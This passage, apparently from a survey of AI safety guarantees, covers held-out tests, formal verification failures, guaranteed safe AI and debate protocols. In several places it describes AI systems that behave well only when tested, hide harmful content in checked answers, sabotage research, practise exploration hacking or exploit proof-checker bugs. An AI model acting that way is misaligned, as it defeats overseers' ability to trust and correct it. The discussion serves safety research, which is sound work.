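The VC theorem is correct, but people who concluded from it that large networks would overfit also assumed that real images and labels are about as hard to learn from as the worst distribution. The random-label experiment shows how much their conclusion depends on this assumption, because the networks did fail to generalize when the labels had no pattern.

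### The held-out test

A test on held-out examples is a much simpler way to bound a model's error. Because the model does not depend on these examples, the formula for a single model applies. With n = 10,000 and 95 percent confidence, the margin is

√( ln(20) / 20,000 ) = 0.012,

or 1.2 percentage points. It is the same for a model with ten weights and one with ten trillion. For error rates close to zero, a sharper formula gives an even smaller margin. Dziugaite and Roy's original networks had test errors of 1.3 to 1.8 percent on 10,000 held-out images, and the upper limits were only half a point higher.

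A held-out test is nearly always better than a generalization bound for measuring a particular model's accuracy. Bounds have an advantage when labeled examples are so scarce that developers want to train on all of them. They can also help explain why a model works, which a test cannot do. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues call the held-out result "essentially silent" as a theory because it does not show what would happen with a wider network or more data.

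The held-out margin assumes that the test examples played no part in training or choosing the model, a condition that is easy to break. If developers compare 1,000 finished models on the same 10,000 examples and keep the best, the formula for N models applies, and the margin rises to 2.2 points. If they use each result to design the next model, even the 2.2-point margin is no longer guaranteed. If test examples leak into the training data, the test is meaningless.

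### New distributions and rare errors

Neither a generalization bound nor a held-out test covers inputs from a different distribution, of which adversarial examples are an extreme case. Suppose a model has a test error of 2 percent, and then a tenth of its inputs start coming from a new source on which it is always wrong. Its error rate rises to 11.8 percent, although any bound proved for the old distribution still holds there.

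Zhu and colleagues extend their theorem to new distributions, but only if labeled examples from the new distribution are available. The model-size term then disappears, leaving an ordinary held-out test on the new data, so the extension does not help with distribution shifts that nobody has seen yet.

Rare errors are a problem even if the distribution never changes. If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate is below 1 in 3,300 with 95 percent confidence. A system that handles a million requests a day could still fail 300 times a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

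Generalization bounds need even more data, because the amount required also grows with the size of the model. For models with no training errors, a sharper bound limits the test error to at most (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n. Even for a model that compresses to one kilobyte, proving a failure rate below one in a million would take about 5.6 billion training examples.

Both methods also treat all errors alike, so misreading a digit counts as much as deleting a company's records. Giving serious errors more weight would address this but widen the margin, which grows with the largest possible loss. If a catastrophe counts as a million ordinary errors, the margin from a held-out test becomes a million times larger.

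Developers can instead collect dangerous situations and test the model on those. This takes far fewer tests than waiting for such situations to come up at random, but it only measures how the model handles the kinds of danger the developers thought to include.

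## Verified software, security proofs and guaranteed safe AI

It takes an enormous number of tests to show that failures are very rare. For ordinary programs, an alternative is formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program does what it should on every input. But researchers have found faults in several programs and cryptographic schemes that had proofs. Where those faults occurred is useful evidence about guaranteed safe AI, a proposal to give AI systems similar proofs of safety.

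### What a correctness proof covers

Formal verification requires a mathematical specification of what the program should do and a model of the machine that runs it. People or AI systems write a proof that the program meets the specification on that machine, and a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq checks every step. Anything the proof takes for granted, including the machine model and the proof assistant, belongs to the trusted computing base. An error there can undermine the guarantee even if every step of the proof is valid.

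*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes lean-zip, a data compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. Testing could not establish this for every file. But the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, so a program that only copied its input would also satisfy it. A useful specification therefore has to include more than this property.

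### Random testing of CompCert

A compiler translates a program into machine code, and a faulty one can break a correct program. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof, first completed around 2005, that its translations preserve the program's behavior. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

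In 2011, Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr published the results of testing 11 C compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They compiled each random program with several compilers, ran the results and compared their outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, silently produced wrong code at some point.

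CompCert's wrong translations came from its then-unverified front end, which reads the C program. Yang and colleagues found no errors in the verified optimization stages, but they found errors in the optimization stages of every other compiler they tested. After CompCert's developers fixed the front end, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more wrong translations.

Two other bugs concerned the machine model. CompCert sometimes generated a PowerPC instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits reserved for it. The model left out this limit, so the proof could not rule out such instructions. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected the instruction.

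### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Distributed systems, in which several computers keep shared data consistent, are harder to isolate from the outside world than compilers. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested the code of three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
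| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A large packet could crash a server |
| Specification | 3 | A specification failed to ensure that each request ran exactly once |
| Verification tools | 2 | A tool could count a crash of the prover as a successful proof |

None of the 16 bugs was in the verified protocols, although Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching and specifically looked for protocol bugs. Most of the bugs violated an assumption about how unverified components behave, such as that the operating system can always send a packet. An engineer can test many of these assumptions without understanding the proof. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to test such assumptions, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

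### Bugs beneath the proof

A test of lean-zip gave a similar result. In April 2026, an AI agent fuzzed it, running it on automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. The tester had removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. In about 106 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code.

It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the code that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved any theorems. That code used a file's stated size without checking it, so a false value made it run out of memory. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, so it affected far more than lean-zip.

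The proof checker can also be wrong. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann expected proof checkers to make it virtually impossible for an AI system to get an invalid proof accepted. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) described a bug that let Lean mark a sham proof of the theorem as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

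A mathematician would probably not trigger such a bug by accident, but an AI agent might, because it tries many proofs and keeps whatever the checker accepts. It could find an error in the checker just as a model can find an error in its evaluator during training. Running a second, independently written checker takes little extra work, and an invalid proof would then have to exploit errors in both.

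### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The work started from existing fuzz tests, each of which feeds generated inputs to one entry point of a library. Claude then proved that the program exits normally for every input under 64 megabytes, of which there are more than 2^500,000,000.

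EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Where Claude had to change the code, the guarantee covers only the patched version.

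The guarantee has several conditions.

| What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|
| 239 entry points | Other ways of using the libraries |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Single-threaded, statically linked programs | Programs that run several threads or load code while running |
| A fixed memory budget | Machines with a different amount of memory |
| A model of Linux on a RISC-V processor | Other processors and hardware faults |
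| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong answers |

The condition that the processor be RISC-V excludes most computers people use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most servers and many PCs. Both projects work with compiled code, so a compiler bug like those Csmith found could not invalidate the result.

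Such conditions easily get lost when people call a program "formally verified". Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people use this phrase for many different things. In October 2025, for example, two companies announced a project to verify all the core chips of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Gunton (2026) later had to explain in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong properties for certain parts of the system.

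Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't ensure that the specification is right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications, building models and choosing assumptions. In the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and a proof that it follows a formal description of Python. OpenNET reports that the interpreter agreed with the standard one on 99.95 percent of more than 1.7 million random programs. The roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases, and only testing could reveal them, because the proof compares the interpreter with the formal description and not with the Python people use.

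### Security proofs by reduction

Cryptographers can rarely prove outright that a scheme is secure, because for digital signatures and most other schemes such a proof would also prove P ≠ NP. Instead, they prove a reduction, a procedure that turns any successful attack on the scheme into an algorithm for some problem X. If X is hard, no such attack exists. The proof assumes that X is hard, which is called a hardness assumption, and also assumes a list of things the attacker can do.

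Suppose an attack takes t steps and succeeds with probability ε. A typical reduction solves X in about the same time, but with a lower success probability, ε/L. If every algorithm for X needs at least T steps divided by its success probability, then

t/ε ≥ T/L.

The number L is the reduction's loss. In an asymptotic security proof, L only has to be polynomial in the key length n. The proof then shows that the success probability of every polynomial-time attack eventually falls below 1/n^k, for every k, as n grows. The proof does not give a key length that is safe to use.

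Suppose L = n^6 and n = 1,024, so L = 2^60. If solving X takes 2^112 steps, the theorem guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2^52 steps, which a computer doing a billion steps per second would finish in 52 days. Such an attack may not exist. The scheme may be as hard to break as X is to solve, but confidence in that comes from failed attacks, not from the theorem. The loss L has the same role as the hidden constant in a running time.

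### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it and the access point exchange four messages to set up a new encryption key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side verify the other's identity. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could still undermine the encryption on nearly every Wi-Fi device of the time.

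The attack did not contradict the theorem, because the attacker never learned the key through the handshake. The security guarantee for the encryption that follows the handshake assumed that a counter value never repeats under the same key, but an attacker could make a device reuse the key with the counter reset. The 2005 proof did not cover when or how often a device installs the key, and nobody had proved that the handshake prevented the counter from repeating.

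As in the distributed systems, the fault was at a boundary between two parts. A proof about the whole running program can remove some of these boundaries. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the Signal messaging protocol directly for the machine code of its standard implementation. One property is forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.

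The proof has about 6.5 million lines and depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. Lean checks the proof, so reviewers can concentrate on the specifications and model. That is still a lot to read, and a mistake like the missing PowerPC limit could be anywhere in it.

### HAWK

A team including researchers at Leiden University designed HAWK, a digital signature scheme, to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was a third-round candidate in the US standards agency NIST's selection of new signature schemes. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a much better attack, found by a researcher and the model Claude Mythos Preview. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day. No production system had used HAWK.

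The scheme depends on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The usual attack is lattice reduction, which looks for short distances in the grid by working on blocks of b dimensions at a time. A common estimate is that this takes 2^(0.292b) steps. The new attack roughly halves the block size an attacker needs. If that lowers b from 400 to 200, the estimate falls from about 10^35 steps to about 4 × 10^17.

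The precondition that failed was the hardness assumption that no method recovers a HAWK key much faster than the known ones. No reduction to a lattice problem can protect against a better algorithm for that problem.

HAWK could still be secure in the asymptotic sense, because the halved exponent still grows with the key length. Its designers could have restored the old number of steps by using longer keys, but that would have made the scheme slower and its signatures larger. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis three months later was the opposite case, since it disproved an asymptotic assumption without making any real formula easier to solve.

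Experts had examined HAWK for two years, while the model needed about 60 hours. Cryptographers trust a hardness assumption mostly because skilled people have tried and failed to refute it. This evidence is weaker once a new kind of searcher becomes available, at least until that searcher has also failed.

### What guaranteed safe AI proposes

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. The guarantee has three components:

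- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI system controls the pump of a 1,000-liter tank and reads the water level once a minute. The safety specification is that the tank never overflows. In the world model, between 0 and 20 liters flow in per minute, and the pump removes 30 liters per minute when it is on. The AI system proposes to run the pump for the next minute whenever the level is 900 liters or more.

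The verifier can prove that this is safe if the tank starts below 900 liters. If a reading is below 900, the level can rise by at most 20 liters before the next reading. If a reading is 900 or more, the pump removes more water than flows in, so the level always stays below 920 liters. The proof covers every pattern of inflow within the limits, and it doesn't require a forecast of the inflow or knowledge of how the AI system arrived at its proposal.

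Dalrymple and colleagues also allow weaker guarantees. The verifier may give a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes correct as computation increases. The estimate has the usual weakness of asymptotic results, because nobody can tell from the theorem alone whether the computation has run long enough.

Their main argument against relying on tests is that an AI system could recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. They also cite civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4 percent per decade after engineers understood the theory better. The comparison supports using models with safety margins. But engineers also learned from many collapses, and an AI system, unlike a bridge, might search for conditions its designers overlooked.

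### The objection that the difficulty moves

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, objects that this approach just shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather put that effort into listing possible dangers directly and asking why each would or wouldn't occur.

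Another of the talk's objections is that even a small model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. This is a strong objection to proving properties of a neural network itself. It is weaker against the tank example, where the verifier checks the proposed action and doesn't need to analyze the network.

Andrew Dickson gives a more detailed version of the argument about world models, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from the proposal's side, quotes several of his points. Dickson argues that a guarantee about the physical world would require detailed data about its current state as well as correct rules for how it changes. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance spacecraft's landing on Mars, but their proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor. Dickson accepts that AI will help write proofs but expects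 the greatest difficulties to come earlier, in modeling and specification.

Both critics use DNA synthesis machines as an example, because some researchers have proposed that these machines should have to prove each sequence harmless. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to demanding a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

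### The reply

According to the reply, every guarantee is indeed relative to a model, but the model can be inexact as long as it is a sound overapproximation. This means that it allows for everything that can really happen, and perhaps for much that can't. For example, the tank's inflow limit of 20 liters is sound if the true inflow never exceeds 20 liters, however irregular the flow is.

For DNA, the reply suggests checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a whole body. This is a much smaller task than the one the critics describe, but the check is cautious and would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It also proves only that a virus cannot infect people in this way, and doesn't cover harms that don't involve entering a cell.

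The reply also adds defenses for when the model is wrong. A runtime monitor compares measurements with the model's predictions and switches control to a simpler backup system if they disagree. Suppose a pipe bursts and 80 liters a minute flow into the tank. The level rises from just under 900 liters to just under 980 by the next reading. The monitor detects a rise of more than 20 liters, and the backup opens an emergency drain in time. If 200 liters a minute flow in, the tank overflows before the next reading.

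Another worry is that a very capable AI system could hide something harmful in an answer that passes every check. The safeguard proposed in the reply is to require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. Many practical tasks have more than one acceptable answer, and for these the proposal is to limit the system's freedom to choose among them. A choice among 1,024 acceptable schedules, for example, can convey up to 10 bits.

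### Comparing the arguments with the record

The critics are right about where failures tend to occur. The faults in CompCert, the three distributed systems, lean-zip and the Wi-Fi handshake were in unverified parts, specifications or models, tools, or the gaps between proofs. Guaranteed safe AI would have similar boundaries wherever sensors and motors connect the verified system to the physical world.

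The same cases are evidence that proofs work. Csmith found errors in the optimization stages of every compiler it tested except the verified one, and a hundred million fuzzing runs found no memory errors in lean-zip's verified code. Engineers can also use a proof to work out where to look for the remaining faults, as Fonseca and colleagues' toolkit shows. Hatfield-Dodds's list of dangers provides no comparable way to establish that everything left off it is safe.

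Verified software had an advantage that most AI systems will lack. Manufacturers publish a precise description of how their processors behave and design the chips to match it, but nobody designs people, markets or ecosystems that way. The reply concedes much of this. It recommends the approach for fields that science understands well and where small changes have predictable effects, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. This restriction is reasonable but excludes much of what people now use AI for.

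Monitoring also protects less against some errors than the tank example suggests. A monitor can react only if the error shows up in its measurements while there is still time to recover. If HAWK had been in use, a signature forged with a recovered key would have passed the same check as a genuine one, so a monitor watching signatures would not have detected the forgery.

This problem is worse when there is an opponent. The reply proposes the approach partly for AI systems that people can no longer safely interact with directly. Such a system might look for real-world effects that the world model omits, much as other searches found the weakness in HAWK and the bug in Lean. A sound overapproximation would defeat that search, but only the people who built the model can judge whether it is sound, and they did not think of the effects it omits.

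### Progress in 2025 and 2026

The reply's forecast that formal verification would take little effort with AI has largely come true for software. The no-crash proofs, the x86 proof and the Signal proof all appeared between October 22 and November 10, 2026. Verified software could make it harder for a rogue AI system to break into critical infrastructure, a use proposed in the reply that does not depend on modeling the physical world.

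Dickson's forecast has also held up, since Tolmach and Klaus now describe specification and modeling as the bottleneck. The software results therefore do not settle the disagreement. The world model in those results is a processor and an operating system, and both sides already agreed that proofs about these are possible.

Physical systems are a better test. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, started the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple, who is listed first on the 2024 proposal. The programme aims to build tools for writing world models and checking AI systems against them, with electricity grids among the possible applications. A grid operator could run a world model alongside the real grid for a year before letting an AI system control anything, and count how often measurements fall outside the model's guaranteed limits. One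 such measurement would prove the model unsound. A year without one would be good evidence that the model is sound in ordinary conditions, but weaker evidence for rare storms or for an AI system that searches for gaps in the model.

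## Debate: an AI safety method with an asymptotic guarantee

Guaranteed safe AI needs a mathematical model of the AI system's surroundings, and nobody can yet write one for much of what people do with AI. Debate is a proposed way to train AI systems without such a model. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a less capable judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Several theorems give conditions under which honesty is the winning strategy.

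### Counting primes by debate

Developers commonly train AI systems by having people rate their answers, but people can't reliably rate work that is too long or too difficult for them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second AI system point out the flaws. The two systems, Alice and Bob, each give an answer and then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

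One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice says there are seven. She must then say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Round | Alice's claims | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
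| 3 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 4 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | Neither is prime | 15 |

The judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. She couldn't have won by giving other counts, because two correct counts never add up to a wrong total. If she had said six at the start and stayed honest, Bob would have had no false claim to pick.

The judge only has to add small numbers and test one number for primality. For a range up to 2^200, the debate takes 200 rounds. But Bob has to know the true counts. To compute them by the best method that Irving and colleagues cite, he would need about 2^100 steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

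### The PSPACE theorem

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer after a debate of polynomial length if both debaters play optimally. By comparison, a polynomial-time judge who only checks a single answer, with no opponent to criticize it, can handle the problems in NP.

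The proof uses the known fact that every PSPACE problem can be written as a game. Alice and Bob take turns making statements, and a quick test at the end decides who wins. Alice can win however Bob replies if the answer to the problem is yes, and otherwise Bob can always win.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally with unlimited computing power and that the judge applies the test without error. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs only O(log n) queries for any problem that debate can decide, where n is the input length.

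Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it identified 59.4 percent of the digits. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, each arguing for a digit announced in advance, the honest player won 88.9 percent of the time. The players could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport them, so the liar had less freedom than a liar arguing in words would have.

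### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, Beth Barnes described a way for a dishonest debater to exploit an opponent's limited computing power. Suppose x is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters know from a fast test that she is wrong. To defend her claim, Alice divides the numbers from 2 to √x into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a divisor of x.

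One of these ten claims is false, but finding it requires factoring x, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. If Bob guesses, he has about a one in ten chance of picking the right range, and he has to guess again in each of about 300 rounds. Alice can't find the false claim either, but she doesn't need to.

This is an obfuscated argument, in which both sides know there is a flaw but neither can find it. The PSPACE theorem still holds, since a Bob with unlimited computing power could factor x. But for debaters with realistic limits, lying can be far easier than refuting the lie. Such arguments also arose unintentionally in Barnes's experiments with human debaters.

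### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument, so she can no longer hide a flaw in a part she hasn't written. Bob points to one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

Their theorem covers any calculation of T steps, some of which may ask for a human judgment. The honest debater needs about T·log(T) steps and always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments is a constant that does not grow with T. The theorem assumes that

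- a person with enough time could check the whole written argument,
- people always give the same answer to the same question, and the debaters can predict it,
- the judge can question separate copies of the debaters that have not seen the rest of the debate.

A second version allows for disagreement among people. For example, Alice reviews the research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out one study because she estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

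This version assumes that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K·ε. The debate then needs O(K²) human judgments, and the honest side wins at least 60 percent of the time. Repeating the debate raises this percentage.

The protocol needs only a constant amount of human judgment, but the constant is large. With K = 1, the published protocol has the judge estimate the raters' opinion to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million answers to a single question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved this theorem in Lean, with somewhat different constants.

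### Prover-estimator debate

Writing out every step gives up the main advantage of the prime-counting debate, which examined one short path through a huge argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, restored it with different roles for the debaters:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how probable each combination of true and false subclaims is.
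3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim for d rounds, and a person judges the last one.

Alice earns a reward when she correctly predicts the direction of an error or inconsistency in Bob's probabilities and receives a penalty when she is wrong, so Bob doesn't have to find the flaw himself.

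In the example of the 600-digit number x, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a divisor and that each range is equally likely to contain it. By his account, each of Alice's subclaims has a 90 percent probability, but they cannot all be true. If Alice bets that 90 percent is too low for one of the ranges, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so she averages zero.

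But a dishonest Bob could give the same numbers if x were prime. Each probability would be only 10 percentage points too low, and the errors would shrink further in later rounds, so an honest Alice would gain little by pointing them out. The protocol cannot distinguish the two cases and rejects the argument in both.

The theorem excludes such arguments by requiring stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ·ε of being wrong. Alice's argument about x needs all ten subclaims, so ρ is 10, and a 10 percent chance of error in each subclaim can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. If a conclusion needs only three of four subclaims, and all four are true, at least two must fail to overturn it, so ρ is 2.

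The main theorem has two parts:

- **Usefulness:** If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, whatever Bob does.
- **Safety:** For every strategy of Alice's, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small number. This part does not require stability.

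So if these conditions hold for nearly all questions, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly at equilibrium, where ε is an error tolerance. At equilibrium, Alice has chosen her strategy expecting Bob to play his best response to it, and he does.

Bob's strategy also requires a polynomial but potentially enormous number of calls to Alice's model, up to about q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question. With q = 4, ρ = 2, d = 10, n = 1,000 and an error rate below 5 percent, this is about 7 × 10^19 calls, ignoring the hidden constant. Training might find a strategy that needs much less computation. In any case, training can't follow the procedure in the proof, because that procedure uses correct answers that would take exponential computing power to obtain.

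According to the July 2026 version, an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed it. A formal proof like the Lean proof from 2023 could have exposed such an error before publication, but the theorem had none.

### The safety case sketch

UK AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, made debate an early focus of the alignment research agenda it published in May 2025. The agenda defines an asymptotic guarantee as a proof that a process with enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data, will produce a system that meets some specification. UK AISI chose to pursue such guarantees because tests of current models may not be strong enough evidence, and full formal verification may be too hard. It also asks for experiments to check that training converges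 and to test whether the theory applies to real models.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what such an argument would need. Their example is an AI system, slightly better than people at AI research, that works inside an AI company. It runs for about 12 hours in a data center with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data center. The main danger they consider is that the system sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The safety case has four key claims:

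1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better with any other policy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system is wrong at most a small share of the time.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The debate theorem supports only claim 2, and only partly. It is meant to show that a debate reaches nearly the same answer as examining every argument and counterargument, with people judging each branch. If those people make the same mistakes throughout, the full examination gives wrong answers too. The safety case therefore also requires that human judges make few systematic errors.

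Claim 1 needs evidence of convergence because the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that training reaches it. Developers can see when further training stops helping, but the system may be stuck at a poor solution. It may also be exploration hacking, deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reinforce. For example, Bob might never use a good counterargument that he doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to get robust guarantees against this and called it a major gap.

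For claim 3, the company would keep using debate to judge the system's actions during deployment and retrain the system at regular intervals. Claim 4 is necessary because some errors remain. If the system takes 10,000 actions in one run and 0.1 percent are wrong, it takes about ten bad actions. A scheming system could choose where to make these errors, and a theorem about averages does not rule that out. The safety argument therefore requires that sabotage take more bad actions than the error rate allows, which Buhl and colleagues call a low-stakes setting.

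They concluded that nobody could yet make a strong safety argument along these lines.

### Experiments with judges and trained debaters

Buhl and colleagues also summarized the experiments published up to 2024, in which debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In one experiment, Arnesen, Rein and Michael improved the judge's accuracy by training language models to win debates through self-play. The benefit did not carry over to tests where the debaters had little or no extra information. Those tests are closer to the intended use, in which the debaters reason better than the judge and do not just know more facts.

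Most of the experiments used the same set of reading-comprehension questions and simple debates with little recursion, so they are weak evidence for theorems about arguments with many levels. UK AISI's agenda listed basic open questions, including whether prover-estimator debate works with people or current AI systems, whether instability is a problem in practice, and how often obfuscated arguments arise.

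In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a forum post about the protocol, Irving said that experiments since 2018 had too little statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question. She would also test whether debate gives the right answer with very high reliability, not whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Her standard is more relevant for a safety case, because a debate that raises accuracy from 60 to 70 percent still leaves far too many errors.

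### Objections to the preconditions

Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Designers can always make a protocol safe by having it reject every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is getting it to accept good arguments that look similar, and she does not think the new protocol does this for her original examples. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, replied that most people who knew about the problem should still see the result as significant. Both agree that it is important to find out how often honest debaters have stable arguments, and Barnes suspects the debaters in her own experiments could have found more stable arguments.

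One way to make an argument stable is to base each subclaim on many independent pieces of evidence. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum note about the 2025 version of the theorem, describes how this can fail when the pieces share a source of error. Suppose 100 pieces of evidence are each wrong 1 percent of the time. The majority is almost never wrong if the errors are independent, but it is wrong 1 percent of the time if all the errors come from the same mistaken assumption, and checking the pieces one by one cannot reveal which is the case. The corrected definition of stability allows for such correlations, but it only limits how fast errors grow. With ρ = 2, an error probability of 0.01 percent at the bottom of a ten-level argument can reach 10 percent at the top.

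Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes two similar models, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or context. He accepted that the guarantee fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model. Developers can partly meet these conditions by using two copies of one model, although the copies may share blind spots.

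Systematic human bias is harder to handle. If people tend to disbelieve claims that sound negative, Alice can word her subclaims to exploit this. Irving called this a big issue. UK AISI has suggested assuming that people are wrong on some unknown small share of questions, and having the protocol report uncertainty whenever errors on that share could reverse the answer.

### Proofs with a single AI system

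*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and proposes a protocol in which a single AI system proves its answer to the judge. Earlier research had shown that such a proof is impossible for some calculations that consult a black box such as human judgment, because the result may depend on every answer the black box gives, and the judge would have to check them all.

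Their main alternative therefore assumes robustness, meaning that the result stays the same if a small share of the human answers change. Suppose a result stays correct with errors in up to 1 percent of the answers. If more than 1 percent of the answers that the AI system reports are false, 300 random checks have at least a 95 percent chance of finding a false one. Otherwise, the result is correct anyway. The full protocol also has to verify that the system asked the right questions and combined the answers properly.

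Robustness resembles stability, so this approach doesn't help with arguments in which every step is essential. The most efficient version also protects only against cheating systems limited to polynomial computing power, so it again relies on the kind of hardness assumption that failed for HAWK. But the approach doesn't need an equally matched opponent, and Chen and colleagues suggest that asking several people the same question could make many tasks robust.

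### Criticism from safety engineers

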